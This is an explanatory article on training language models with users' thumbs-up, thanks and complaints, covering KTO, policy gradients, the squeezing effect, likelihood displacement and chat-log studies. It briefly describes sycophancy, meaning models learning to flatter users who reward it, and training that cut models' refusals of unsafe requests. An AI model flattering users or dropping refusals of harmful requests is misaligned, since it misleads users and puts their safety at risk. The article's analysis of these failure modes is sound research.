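# Training language models on user approval and disapproval: the method and how it can degrade a model

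## What it means to train a model on users' approval and disapproval

Training on user approval and disapproval adjusts a language model after its release, using the reactions of the people who talk to it. A user may thank the model, click a thumbs-down button, complain, or rephrase a request. The developer records which answers drew good or bad reactions, then changes the model to make the well-received answers more likely and the badly received ones less likely. A reaction's *polarity* is whether it is positive or negative. *Polarity-only training* uses the polarity and ignores everything else the user said. Researchers disagree about whether it improves or damages a model, and only a few experiments are relevant.

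### How developers build a chat model, and why they want more data

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. It can then continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, uses the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to show what those stages change. After pretraining alone, a model gives George W. Bush and continues with state governors, executive orders and calendar trivia, whereas after the later stages it gives only his name and dates in office.

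Those later stages begin with instruction fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to reproduce good answers to many sample requests. In preference training, which comes next, annotators pick the better of two answers to the same request. The developer uses these choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores any answer as a substitute for human judgment. The chat model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chat model close to the *reference model*, a frozen copy of its starting point, because a model trained only to raise the score may stop producing grammatical text. Many developers now add a round of training on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

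An *LLM judge* is an ordinary language model prompted to grade an answer or choose between two. It does a similar job to a reward model but needs no special training. Researchers use both to measure whether training on user feedback worked, so the flaws of both matter. Lambert reports that language models grade inconsistently and favour their own output. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) points to a preference for longer answers regardless of quality.

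Human preference data is expensive. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one piece costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000. A label from an LLM judge costs less than a cent, but it carries the judge's systematic biases into the training data. Conversations with users accumulate whether or not anyone trains on them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran an automatic detector over a public log of one million conversations and found about 174,000 reactions, without paying an annotator for each one. Logs also contain requests from people who want something done, which a vendor's annotators can only approximate.

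### The method in four steps

It starts with a log. The service stores each request, each answer, and whatever the user did next.

Then comes detection, which means deciding which of the user's actions are reactions to an answer. *Explicit feedback* is a rating the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs up or a number of stars, and it needs little detecting. *Implicit feedback* is a reaction that someone has to infer from what the user says or does next: thanks, a correction, a rephrased request, a click on the copy button. (Don-Yehiya and colleagues draw the line elsewhere. They call a typed "thank you" explicit, because the words refer directly to the answer.)

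It is easy to misjudge approval or disapproval when inferring it from users' behavior. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a paper on fitting a model to individual users, observes that a follow-up message may advance the task rather than revise the answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found such a case. A user asked a model how it worked, got an explanation, and then asked "Can I make you on my own computer?" The detector classified this as a complaint about missing information, while the human annotators read it as a new question. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a satisfied user may not copy the answer, so the lack of a reaction does not imply disapproval. Users also react to some answers more readily than others. In a live product, *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) found that users often skipped the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and saved it for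 the final, concrete answer. A model that learns from those clicks will tend to ask fewer questions and write longer answers.

In the third step, the developer reduces each reaction to a plus or a minus, and in the fourth, retrains the model on the labelled answers. One form of retraining, *positives-only fine-tuning*, discards the answers labelled minus and trains the model to imitate those labelled plus. Other objectives also make the model less likely to produce the answers labelled minus.

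A hypothetical example illustrates all four steps. A user pastes in a table of monthly rainfall and asks for a program that draws it as a line chart. The model writes a thirty-line program that runs and draws the line correctly, with the months along the bottom, but leaves the vertical axis unlabeled. The user types "you forgot to label the y-axis". The model adds one line to the program and returns it, and the user replies "perfect, thanks".

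The log now contains two answers and two reactions. A detector labels the complaint as a correction of the first program and the thanks as praise for the second. Reduction turns these labels into a minus and a plus. Retraining then makes all thirty lines of the first program less likely as a reply to the original request, and makes the second program more likely as a reply to the request and the complaint together.

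The minus doesn't record that the fault was an omission, that one more line would fix it, or that the other thirty lines were fine. A program that wiped the user's hard disk would have received the same minus. The plus is also less useful than it looks, because it reinforces adding a label just after a user has asked for one, which the model could evidently do already. The training data contains no first answer that includes the label.

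The *feedback content* of a reaction is the information it gives about the answer, here that the label is missing. A developer who kept this content could have a model rewrite the first program with the axis labelled, then train on the rewritten program as the reply to the original request. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) built and tested a method of this kind in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, whose opening example is a user asking for a y-axis label.

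### Five kinds of reaction, two labels

Don-Yehiya and colleagues sorted the reactions they found in chat logs into five categories, four negative and one positive. They wanted categories that a reader could recognise from the text, without guessing at the user's mood. The last two columns of the table below compare what each reaction can contain with what polarity-only training keeps.

| Reaction | Typical wording | Possible content | Label kept |
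|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | The answer missed the point; the new wording may show how | − |
| Correction with details | "No, I wanted you to..." | What was wrong, or how to fix it | − |
| Correction without details | "That's incorrect" | The answer was wrong | − |
| Request for clarification | "Was it like that?" | The answer left out something the user expected | − |
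| Praise | "Thank you!" | The user approves, sometimes for a stated reason | + |

When feedback is reduced to two labels, approval and disapproval, the only complaint that keeps most of its meaning is a bare "that's incorrect." A request for clarification loses the most. Don-Yehiya and colleagues place it between praise and the other complaints, since a user who asks for more detail usually thinks the answer was heading the right way. With two labels, it counts against the answer as much as a flat rejection does.

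Liu and colleagues used the same categories at three levels of detail: six labels (the five above plus "no feedback"), three labels (positive, negative, none), and two labels (feedback, no feedback). Training on polarity alone uses the three-label version, but what counts as negative can vary between experiments. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained on negative examples, they kept only the two kinds of correction, because they assumed these carried the strongest negative signal, and left out rephrasings and requests for clarification.

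Praise doesn't always mean that the model succeeded, because users also thank it for trying. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) describes a simulated shopper who asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The model bought nothing, but the shopper thanked it warmly for its help and left. The component that read reactions gave this one the top score, so the failed attempt went into the training data as a success. Polite users therefore lower the *label precision*, which is the share of answers labelled good that really were good. Reading the words more carefully helps in a case like this one, but not when the user sincerely believes that a failed task has succeeded.

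### A label on one answer, a choice between two

User reactions also differ from ordinary preference data in that a chat user normally sees and reacts to one answer, while an annotator compares two answers to the same prompt.

The difference shows up in the mathematics. The usual way to train a reward model, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, set out, assumes that for a prompt *x* the probability of a person preferring answer *A* to answer *B* is

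P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ),

where *r* is the score of an answer and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two scores counts. If the prompt is hard, or the annotator is in a generous mood, both scores move together and the shift cancels. A lone thumbs up has nothing to cancel against, so it mixes the quality of the answer with the difficulty of the task and the temper of the user.

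*CharacterFlywheel* reports that the ratio of positive to negative labels varied a good deal between uses of the product, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model trained on such labels can predict them fairly well by identifying the use, without assessing the answer.

Comparisons are also limited, because the preferred answer is only the better of the two shown and, as Lambert notes, both may be wrong. A label on a single answer at least indicates whether the rater found it acceptable.

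The main argument for good-or-bad labels on single answers, made by Ethayarajh and colleagues, is that they are cheaper, faster to collect and more abundant than comparisons, and that volume might make up for a weaker signal. Their training objective, KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), needs only one such label per answer and has become the standard tool for experiments on chat logs. Chat logs do occasionally contain comparisons. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that when a user rephrases a request and the second answer is better, the two exchanges can serve as a preference pair, but this applies to only one of the five categories of feedback.

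### From self-feeding chatbots to the claim of degradation

Researchers were trying to learn from users before today's chat models existed. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding chatbot" that estimated after each turn how satisfied its partner was. If the partner seemed content, the chatbot saved the partner's reply as an example of good conversation. If not, it apologised, asked what it should have said, and saved the answer. Adding both kinds of saved material to 20,000 human conversation examples raised the model's accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7%, where accuracy is the share of test turns in which the model picked the true human reply out of twenty candidates.

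An appendix to the same paper describes an early case in which training on approval made a model worse. The team also trained the chatbot on its own replies when users seemed satisfied with them, which is essentially fine-tuning on positive examples only. Accuracy fell from 30.3% to 22.7%, and from 44.7% to 40.4% with a larger starting set of 131,000 examples. Adding the chatbot's replies without any filter lowered accuracy further, to 19.3% and 39.0%, so the users' approval carried some information, but not enough to prevent the harm. When the team tried to build a stricter detector for really good replies, its precision peaked at 0.70 even when it had to find only a tenth of them. The chatbot was a tiny network that chose its replies from a fixed stock, so these results may be a poor guide to modern models. Still, it is suggestive that training on the chatbot's approved replies hurt accuracy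 when training on the users' own words had helped.

Five years later, Don-Yehiya and colleagues applied the idea to logs of modern chat models. They extracted users' reactions, reduced them to positive and negative, and reported that training on them improved models. Liu and colleagues took up that work in a paper for the 2025 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing. In their introduction, they describe the approach as promoting responses that drew positive feedback and suppressing those that drew negative feedback. They call it "simple and intuitive" but write that it "can lead to model degradation".

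The claim comes from that sentence. The word "can" means that the harm happened in at least one setting, without specifying how often it happens. The claim does not appear in the abstract, and the results section describes the outcome of the same training runs, on two fairly small models, as "mixed".

Degradation, in the strict sense, is a fall in a model's measured quality below its level before the training. A method that improves a model less than another method does has not degraded it. The measure could be a benchmark score. Liu and colleagues used two sets of test questions, MT-Bench and WildBench, with GPT-4 as the LLM judge. The measure could also be a particular skill. In Kongsilp's simulated shop, the models that performed worst almost entirely stopped completing purchases, which they had sometimes managed before any training.

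Other kinds of harm may not affect such scores. One is *sycophancy*, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Users may well reward it, in which case the approval rate rises as the model gets worse. Another is unsafe compliance. In their logs, Liu and colleagues found users praising models for going along with requests that the models should have refused, and polarity-only training would count each of those answers as a success. A general benchmark of helpful answers might detect neither problem, and an LLM judge that favors long, agreeable text could even score the result as an improvement.

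## Theory: what a positive or negative label does to a model

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a raw score, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of a whole answer *y* to prompt *x*, written π(y|x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Training methods work with the logarithm of π(y|x) because it turns the product into a sum.

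The training objective determines how hard a label pushes log π(y|x) up or down, and when the push stops. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) tried three objectives: fine-tuning on positives only, a policy gradient with signed rewards, and KTO. In its method, RESPECT, a model plays a picture-selection game with people, sorts their follow-up messages into positive, neutral and negative, and is retrained on the result.

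### Imitating the praised answers

Positives-only fine-tuning maximises the sum of log π(y|x) over the praised answers. Instruction fine-tuning has the same objective but uses human-written answers instead of the model's own. A log-probability cannot rise above zero, which it reaches when the model gives the answer a probability of 1, so training has a natural end.

An idealised case gives a sense of what to expect. Suppose many users send the same prompt, the model gives answer *y* with probability π(y), and a share a(y) of the users who see *y* praise it. Praised answers then appear in the log in proportion to π(y)·a(y), and a model that fits the log perfectly ends at

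π_new(y) = π(y) · a(y) / ā,

where ā is the approval rate averaged over everything the model said. An answer becomes more likely if its approval rate is above that average.

Suppose a model gives answers A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and only D is correct. If users praise D 90% of the time and each wrong answer 30% of the time, training on the praised answers raises D's probability from 0.05 to about 0.14. The model improves even though only about 14% of the praised answers are correct (the label precision). Praising all wrong answers at the same rate therefore mostly slows learning. Errors that favour one wrong answer are worse. If users find A more persuasive than D and praise it more often, A's lead over D grows with every round.

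The calculation assumes that the model trains only on its own approved replies. Hancock and colleagues added their chatbot's approved replies to a set of human-written examples, which were presumably better than the chatbot's replies, and accuracy fell.

### A minus has no floor

A policy gradient with signed rewards uses the complaints as well. For each logged answer, Chen and colleagues change the model's parameters in the direction

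c · R · ∇ log P(answer | context),

where ∇ log P is the direction that raises the answer's log-probability fastest. The reward R is +1 for a positive reaction, 0 for a neutral one and −0.1 for a negative one. The factor *c* is 1 unless the reward is negative, in which case it is P/p, the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model originally gave it.

The factor is there because log P cannot rise above zero but falls to minus infinity as P approaches 0. Cutting the probability of a disliked answer from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers log P by 2.3, and so does every further tenfold cut. An objective that rewards a lower log P can therefore keep improving forever on an answer that the model no longer gives, and a handful of old complaints can come to dominate the training.

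Multiplying ∇ log P by P/p removes the problem. Since ∇ log P equals ∇P / P, the product is ∇P / p, which is the gradient of the probability, up to a constant. Unlike its logarithm, a probability has a lower limit, which is zero. If the model gave an answer with probability p = 0.15 and P has since dropped to 0.05, the next push against that answer has a third of the original strength.

In the picture game, the answers are short commands to select or deselect images. Chat answers run to hundreds of tokens, so the ratio varies much more. If each of 300 tokens becomes 2% less likely, P/p drops to about 1/430, and the complaint has almost no further effect. A 2% rise per token would multiply the push by about 380. A developer using this factor on long answers would have to normalise it for length.

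The developer's choice of zero point for rewards also matters. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) subtracted a running average of past rewards from each new reward, and found that this helped most when the rewards were noisy. Subtracting the average also turns a below-average rating into a negative reward, even if the user meant it as mild approval.

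### Where the suppressed probability goes

Probabilities sum to one, so lowering the probability of one answer raises the total probability of the others. Suppose a model gives answers A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and a user rightly complains about C. If each answer is a single choice with its own logit, the gradient of log π(C) is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 on C's logit and minus the answer's probability on each of the other logits. One unit step against this gradient lowers C's logit by 0.85 and raises A's by 0.50, B's by 0.30 and D's by 0.05. After the softmax, the probabilities of A, B, C and D are about 0.61, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.04.

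The wrong answer A has gained 11 percentage points and the correct answer D has lost a fifth of its probability, although nobody praised A or criticised D. If C's lost probability had gone to the other answers in proportion to their probabilities, D would have risen to 0.056. But each of their logits rises by that answer's own probability, so the most likely answer's logit rises most.

The table gives the result of one step for several possible labels.

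| Label | A (wrong) | B (wrong) | C (wrong) | D (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Minus on C | 0.612 | 0.301 | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Minus on C, weight 0.1 | 0.514 | 0.302 | 0.135 | 0.049 |
| Minus on A | 0.324 | 0.433 | 0.186 | 0.056 |
| Plus on D | 0.387 | 0.284 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| Plus on A | 0.674 | 0.182 | 0.106 | 0.039 |

A justified complaint about C lowers the probability of the correct answer, D, as much as mistaken praise for A does. But a complaint about A, the model's most likely answer, raises D's probability. The harm comes from suppressing answers that the model was already unlikely to give.

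Repeating the unit step against C makes this worse. A second step brings A to 0.71 and D to 0.025, and a third brings them to 0.80 and 0.015. By then C has fallen to 0.002, so the later steps can lower it very little and mainly shift probability from B and D to A.

Complaints can still be useful in principle. Suppose users complain about every wrong answer and praise nothing, and the developer applies complaints about each answer as often as the model gives it. Most complaints then fall on A. For small steps, the combined effect is the same as applying praise for D alone as often as the model gives D. In both cases, A's logit falls by 0.025 and D's rises by 0.0475. Problems arise when the logged complaints don't match how often the model gives each wrong answer. The log may come from an older version or a different model, the developer may train on it many times while the model changes, or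 users may complain about only some wrong answers.

The simplest protection is to give negative labels a small weight. With RESPECT's weight of 0.1, the step against C lowers D by only a thousandth. Scaling by P/p helps when steps are repeated. It would shrink a second full-size step to about a third of its size, leaving D at 0.034 instead of 0.025.

A reference model can do more than this. When a developer maximises reward minus β times the model's divergence from the reference, the best possible model has a known form, which Ethayarajh and colleagues give as

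π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( reward / β ).

With a reward of −1 for C, 0 for the rest and β = 1, this gives probabilities of 0.55, 0.33, 0.06 and 0.055. The unlabelled answers, including D, gain the probability that C loses, in proportion to their original probabilities. So the drift towards the favourite comes from the path that gradient steps take, and a penalty on the whole distribution would correct it if training ran long enough. But to compute that penalty, the developer needs answers that the current model might give, and a fixed log contains only earlier answers.

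### KTO: pushes that fade

KTO builds a brake into the loss for each label. It starts from the log-ratio of an answer's probability under the model and under the reference model:

r(x, y) = log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

If the two models are equally likely to give the answer, r is 0, and if the trained model is twice as likely to give it, r is 0.69. KTO compares r with a baseline, z₀, which measures how far the model has drifted overall by averaging the log-ratio over the answers the model would give now. Sampling those answers is slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues pair each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and set the average to zero if it is negative.

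Three settings complete the objective. β controls how soon the push fades, and λ_D and λ_U weight the good ("desirable") and bad ("undesirable") labels. With σ as the logistic function, the losses are

good label: λ_D · [ 1 − σ( β(r − z₀) ) ]

bad label: λ_U · [ 1 − σ( β(z₀ − r) ) ].

Suppose β = 0.1, both weights are 1 and z₀ = 2. If a well-received 300-token answer has r = 7, each token is on average about 2% more likely than under the reference model. For this answer, β(r − z₀) is 0.5, σ(0.5) is about 0.62, and the loss is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. For a badly received answer with r = −8, β(z₀ − r) is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27.

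KTO pushes on an answer's log-probability with strength λβσ(1 − σ), which is 0.024 upwards for the good answer and 0.020 downwards for the bad one. If training lowers the bad answer to r = −48, its loss drops to 0.007 and the push to 0.0007, about a thirtieth of what it was. KTO's downward push therefore fades out as the bad answer is suppressed, which doesn't happen when training simply minimises log P.

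At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference, so r and z₀ are zero and every label pushes with strength β/4, the most that KTO can apply at a given weight. The first update is a signed policy gradient in which a negative label counts as much as a positive one, and its direction follows the arithmetic of the four-answer example. Ethayarajh and colleagues treat the baseline z₀ as a constant when they compute the gradient, so it changes how soon the pushes fade but doesn't affect where the probability taken from a disliked answer goes. It therefore cannot pull the model back from a drift towards A.

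### What the KTO experiments show

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO mainly on preference datasets, splitting each pair into one good and one bad example. They then changed parts of the loss to see which ones mattered. The table gives some of their results for a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 chose the better answers. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and BBH tests a mixture of reasoning tasks. Both are scored by exact match. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the standard method for training on pairs.

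| Training | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, standard | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO, z₀ fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, no reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 |
| KTO, half weight on good labels | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO, no fading of the push | 42.0 | 6.1 |

The row with one answer per prompt is closest to a chat log, and it keeps most of the gain. The last row is the most informative about polarity-only training. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the logistic function with a straight line, so each label had the same strength however far the answer had already moved. The objective then amounts to the answer's log-probability with a plus or minus sign. The BBH score collapsed to 6.1, while the GSM8K score stayed slightly above that of supervised fine-tuning. A drop that large on an exact-match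 test may partly reflect a change in how the model formats its answers. Halving the weight on good labels also took BBH well below supervised fine-tuning. In both cases, a change in the training setup made good-and-bad labels harmful on the same data where they had otherwise helped.

The paper's claim about lopsided data is based on a separate test, in which Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded a random 90% of the good examples for Llama-7B, leaving one good answer for every ten bad ones. They recommend setting the weights so that the good labels together count for 1 to 1.5 times as much as the bad ones, so they set the weight on good examples (λ_D) to 13.33 and the weight on bad examples (λ_U) to 1. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model still did better than one trained with DPO.

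That is good evidence that KTO can cope with scarce positives, but the remaining positives were as reliable as before. In a log of user reactions with the same imbalance, one mistaken "thanks" would weigh as much as thirteen complaints. In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of good to bad examples for a diffusion model, which refines a whole text in parallel, and also found that the good ones mattered more. The trained model beat the original in 65.9% of comparisons on one dataset of single-answer labels.

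The KTO paper offers two proofs about noisy labels but no experiment that deliberately adds wrong ones. The first proof shows that an example's influence shrinks to zero as its log-ratio moves far from the baseline in either direction. If an answer labeled "good" has become very unlikely under the model, the label may be wrong, and KTO gives the example almost no weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that KTO may also ignore correct labels that are hard to learn. The protection develops only during training, because at the start every log-ratio is zero and a wrong label affects the model as strongly as a correct one.

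The second proof concerns users who disagree about the only two possible answers, *a* and *b*, with a share *p* of them, more than half, preferring *a*. DPO's optimum can still favour *b* if the reference model favoured it strongly enough. With *p* = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the reference model would have to favour *b* by a factor of about 58. A KTO update with equal weights always shifts the odds towards *a*. The comparison is slightly uneven, since it sets DPO's final state against the direction of a single KTO step. It also covers only disagreement in which the majority is right, and if most users prefer a flattering answer, KTO moves the model towards flattery.

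### One bit for a whole answer

Every objective so far uses a single label for the whole answer. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so a positive or negative label multiplies every term by the same number. Kreutzer and colleagues point out that in translation, a reward for the whole sentence reinforces all its words equally, regardless of how much each contributed to the sentence's quality. *Credit assignment* is the task of working out which part deserved the reward.

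Every token in an answer gets the same label, but the label pushes some tokens more than others. The size of the push on a token's logit is one minus the token's probability, so a token that the model gave a 99% chance gets a push of 0.01, and one that it gave a 20% chance gets a push of 0.80. In the rainfall program from the hypothetical example, a negative label would barely change the fixed syntax. It would mostly affect the places where the model made a choice, such as variable names, chart style or comments. The missing axis label has no token in the answer, so the negative label can only act on what the model wrote instead.

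Having many labelled answers can partly make up for labels that don't identify which tokens were at fault. Training raises the probability of tokens in praised answers and lowers it in criticised ones. These changes roughly cancel for tokens that appear equally often in both, while tokens that appear mostly in criticised answers become less likely. This depends on having enough examples of the same fault in different contexts.

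Word-level rewards need fewer examples. Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded each word of a translated product title on a shopping site according to whether it appeared in the buyer's search query, so translating "lock" as *candado* earned credit if the buyer had typed *candado*. Because this method uses the buyer's words, it no longer trains the model only on positive or negative labels.

### Logs with one answer per prompt

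Machine translation services, like chat services, normally log one answer per prompt. The theory of what can go wrong with such logs comes from machine translation research. *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) described the problem, and *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler, 2017) proved when it arises.

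The obvious objective multiplies the reward for each logged translation by the probability that the new model gives to that translation, then averages the results over the log. With rewards between 0 and 1, a model maximises this average by giving a probability of 1 to every logged translation with a reward above zero. On a five-star scale, that includes one-star translations, since even a small reward adds to the total. The objective contains no information about alternative translations, so copying the log is optimal.

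One repair divides the objective by the total probability of the logged translations, so that raising the probability of a poor translation reduces the weight of good ones. Lawrence and colleagues proved that this version also has a degenerate solution. The objective reaches its maximum when at least one top-rated translation has some probability and all lower-rated ones have none. If users praised 700 of 1,000 logged answers and criticised 300, with rewards of 1 and 0, a model would get a perfect score by giving no probability to the 300 and some probability to just one of the 700.

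They also point out that nothing in the log controls where the freed probability goes. It may go to outputs that are worse than the logged ones, making the new system worse than the one that produced the log. The four-answer example is a specific case of this problem.

Lawrence and colleagues' solution is to train a second model that estimates a reward for any output, including outputs that no user has seen. Training can then shift probability towards outputs with high estimated rewards. In their simulations, the repaired objective alone improved the translation of TED talks by 0.67 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, and adding the reward estimate raised the gain to 2.02. A system tuned on the human translations gained 2.82. On news, the reward estimate made less difference, with a gain of 0.94 without it and 1.13 with it.

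The objective has a provably degenerate optimum, but it still improved the system because the researchers stopped training when quality on a validation set peaked. The feedback was also free of noise, since they computed it from human translations. They suggest that such logs also work better than the theory implies because the same phrase appears in many sentences, with different translations and different rewards, which supplies some of the missing comparisons. Chat logs should benefit in the same way where many users ask for similar things.

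### Likelihood displacement and the squeezing effect

Most of the research on misplaced probability concerns training on pairs of answers. DPO widens the gap between the log-probabilities of a preferred and a rejected answer, and this gap can widen even when both fall. If the preferred answer's probability drops from 0.10 to 0.05 and the rejected answer's from 0.10 to 0.005, the gap in log-probability grows from 0 to 2.3, while 14.5 percentage points of probability move to answers outside the pair.

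In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called a fall in the preferred answer's probability during training *likelihood displacement*. They call it benign if the probability goes to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. To study it in the simplest setting, they trained models on one prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and that of "Yes" rose sharply. Other cases were harmless; when they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", for example, nearly all the probability moved from "Yes" to variants such as "yes".

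The proofs explain the difference. A model stores a vector for each token, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. Training on a pair moves the model in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two vectors are similar, as with "No" and "Never", their common part, roughly "disagreement", cancels out, and what remains may point towards "Yes". The theorems cover training on a single pair in the limit of very small steps, and assume that the model's internal representation of each text can be adjusted freely. Real networks do not meet these conditions, but a similarity score derived from the theory correctly ranked subsets of two real datasets by how much displacement they caused.

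Razin and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the model's own answers. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, because the model already refused most of the time. After training, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the fall. Adding a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred answer also prevented it, though refusal rates rose less than with the filtered pairs. Razin and colleagues add that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is usually benign there.

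Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyzed the negative half of the update separately, which makes their work more relevant to single labels. They proved that in logistic regression, pushing down one option always lowers its probability and raises that of the most probable other option. They call this the *squeezing effect*, and the rise of A from 0.50 to 0.61 is an example. Likely options also tend to gain probability while unlikely ones lose it. The effect tends to be stronger when the model is already confident, and strongest when the suppressed option was improbable to start with. Their experiments with language models agree with this account, although they caution that positive pushes and the dependence between tokens make the effect more complicated in practice.

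*DPO-Shift* (2025) confirms the effect, reporting that *DPO* training lowered the probability of preferred answers on held-out test prompts as well as on the training data. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already assigns a low probability. These answers keep producing a large, noisy gradient after the model has nothing left to learn from them. On this analysis, preference training has no inherent flaw, and regulating that gradient should be enough to prevent squeezing.

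In *SLIME*, Afanasyev and Iov (2026) add a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred answer. They also add a penalty that grows when individual tokens of the rejected answer become too improbable, on the grounds that rejected answers are often fluent and partly right. They report better scores than DPO on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters.

*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (November 2026) reports an error that is harder to repair. Its models began with accurate probabilities for a set of outcomes and were then trained on paired comparisons. With 16 comparisons, 33 percentage points of probability moved to outcomes whose true probability was zero, and with 64 or more, 38 to 43 points did. The optimum of the training objective, computed in advance, also misplaces 38 points, so more data cannot average the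 error away. In squeezing, by contrast, probability moves to the output that was already most likely, so training probably misplaces probability through more than one mechanism.

### How much of this applies to single labels

The Bradley-Terry result depends on the formula for comparing two answers, which objectives for single labels do not use. Razin and colleagues' main mechanism requires a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. A chat log comes close to providing such a pair when a user complains about one answer and then thanks the model for the next, as with the two versions of the rainfall program, but the two prompts differ. Razin and colleagues did not test KTO and leave it for future work.

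Squeezing is more likely to carry over to unpaired labels, because it results from applying a negative gradient through a softmax, which does not require a pair. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies the same argument to reinforcement learning and to methods that make a model forget material.

The most direct test comes from Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*. They trained models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their method samples several answers to each problem and makes the wrong ones less likely relative to the right ones. Such training tends to raise the success rate on a single attempt. But the chance of getting at least one correct answer in 128 attempts did not rise steadily with more training, which Huo and colleagues attribute to squeezing. They alternated this training with rounds in which the model imitated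 a selection of its own sampled answers, favouring improbable ones. On one contest benchmark, the success rate in 128 attempts rose by 10 points to 63.3% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Here squeezing made the model's answers less varied while its first answers improved. Unlike a chat log, the training data had the advantages of labels from a program that checks answers and several labelled answers to each problem.

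Ethayarajh and colleagues report one observation about KTO itself, in their advice on settings. If the learning rate is too high, the log-ratios of both good and bad answers decline, when only those of the bad answers should. This is likelihood displacement in training on single labels, though they use a different name for it. A developer can detect it without a judge or benchmark by tracking the log-probability of the praised answers during training.

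## Studies of chat logs: what praise and complaints contain

The effect of plus and minus labels depends on which answers receive them, and researchers can study that by reading chat logs, without training a model. Most of the evidence comes from two public logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, from a website that people use mainly to test and compare models. WildChat contains conversations with GPT models from a free chat service whose users agreed to share them. WildChat users had a real task to finish more often than LMSYS-Chat-1M users did.

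### How often users react, and in which direction

Don-Yehiya and colleagues started with the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. One of them read the 223 that were in English and inoffensive, and found 101 reactions in 77 of them. Users repeated or rephrased their request 37 times, asked for clarification 24 times, gave a detailed correction 18 times and a bare one 13 times. Only 9 reactions were praise. A second annotator reread 68 of the conversations, and the two agreed fairly well on which messages contained a reaction, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce.)

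The team then ran an automatic detector over the whole log and extracted about 15 complaints for every expression of praise. This did not surprise them, since a complaint may get the user a better answer, while thanks brings no practical benefit. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of 372 software developers who used a chat assistant called Cider Chat, offers a similar explanation. If this explanation is right, the ratio is a poor measure of how many answers were bad.

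A different way of counting can reverse the balance. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, had GPT-5 rate the quality of an interaction from one sampled message, the ten before it and the two after it. According to eDiscovery Today's summary of the study, *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), good reactions outnumbered bad ones by over four to one by mid-2025. The models were newer, and a classifier that infers satisfaction from context can count satisfied users who never say "thank you". But people find interaction quality hard to judge. According to Thoughtful Technologist's critique of the study, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, the human annotators who checked the classifier agreed only weakly with each other on it (a kappa of 0.13).

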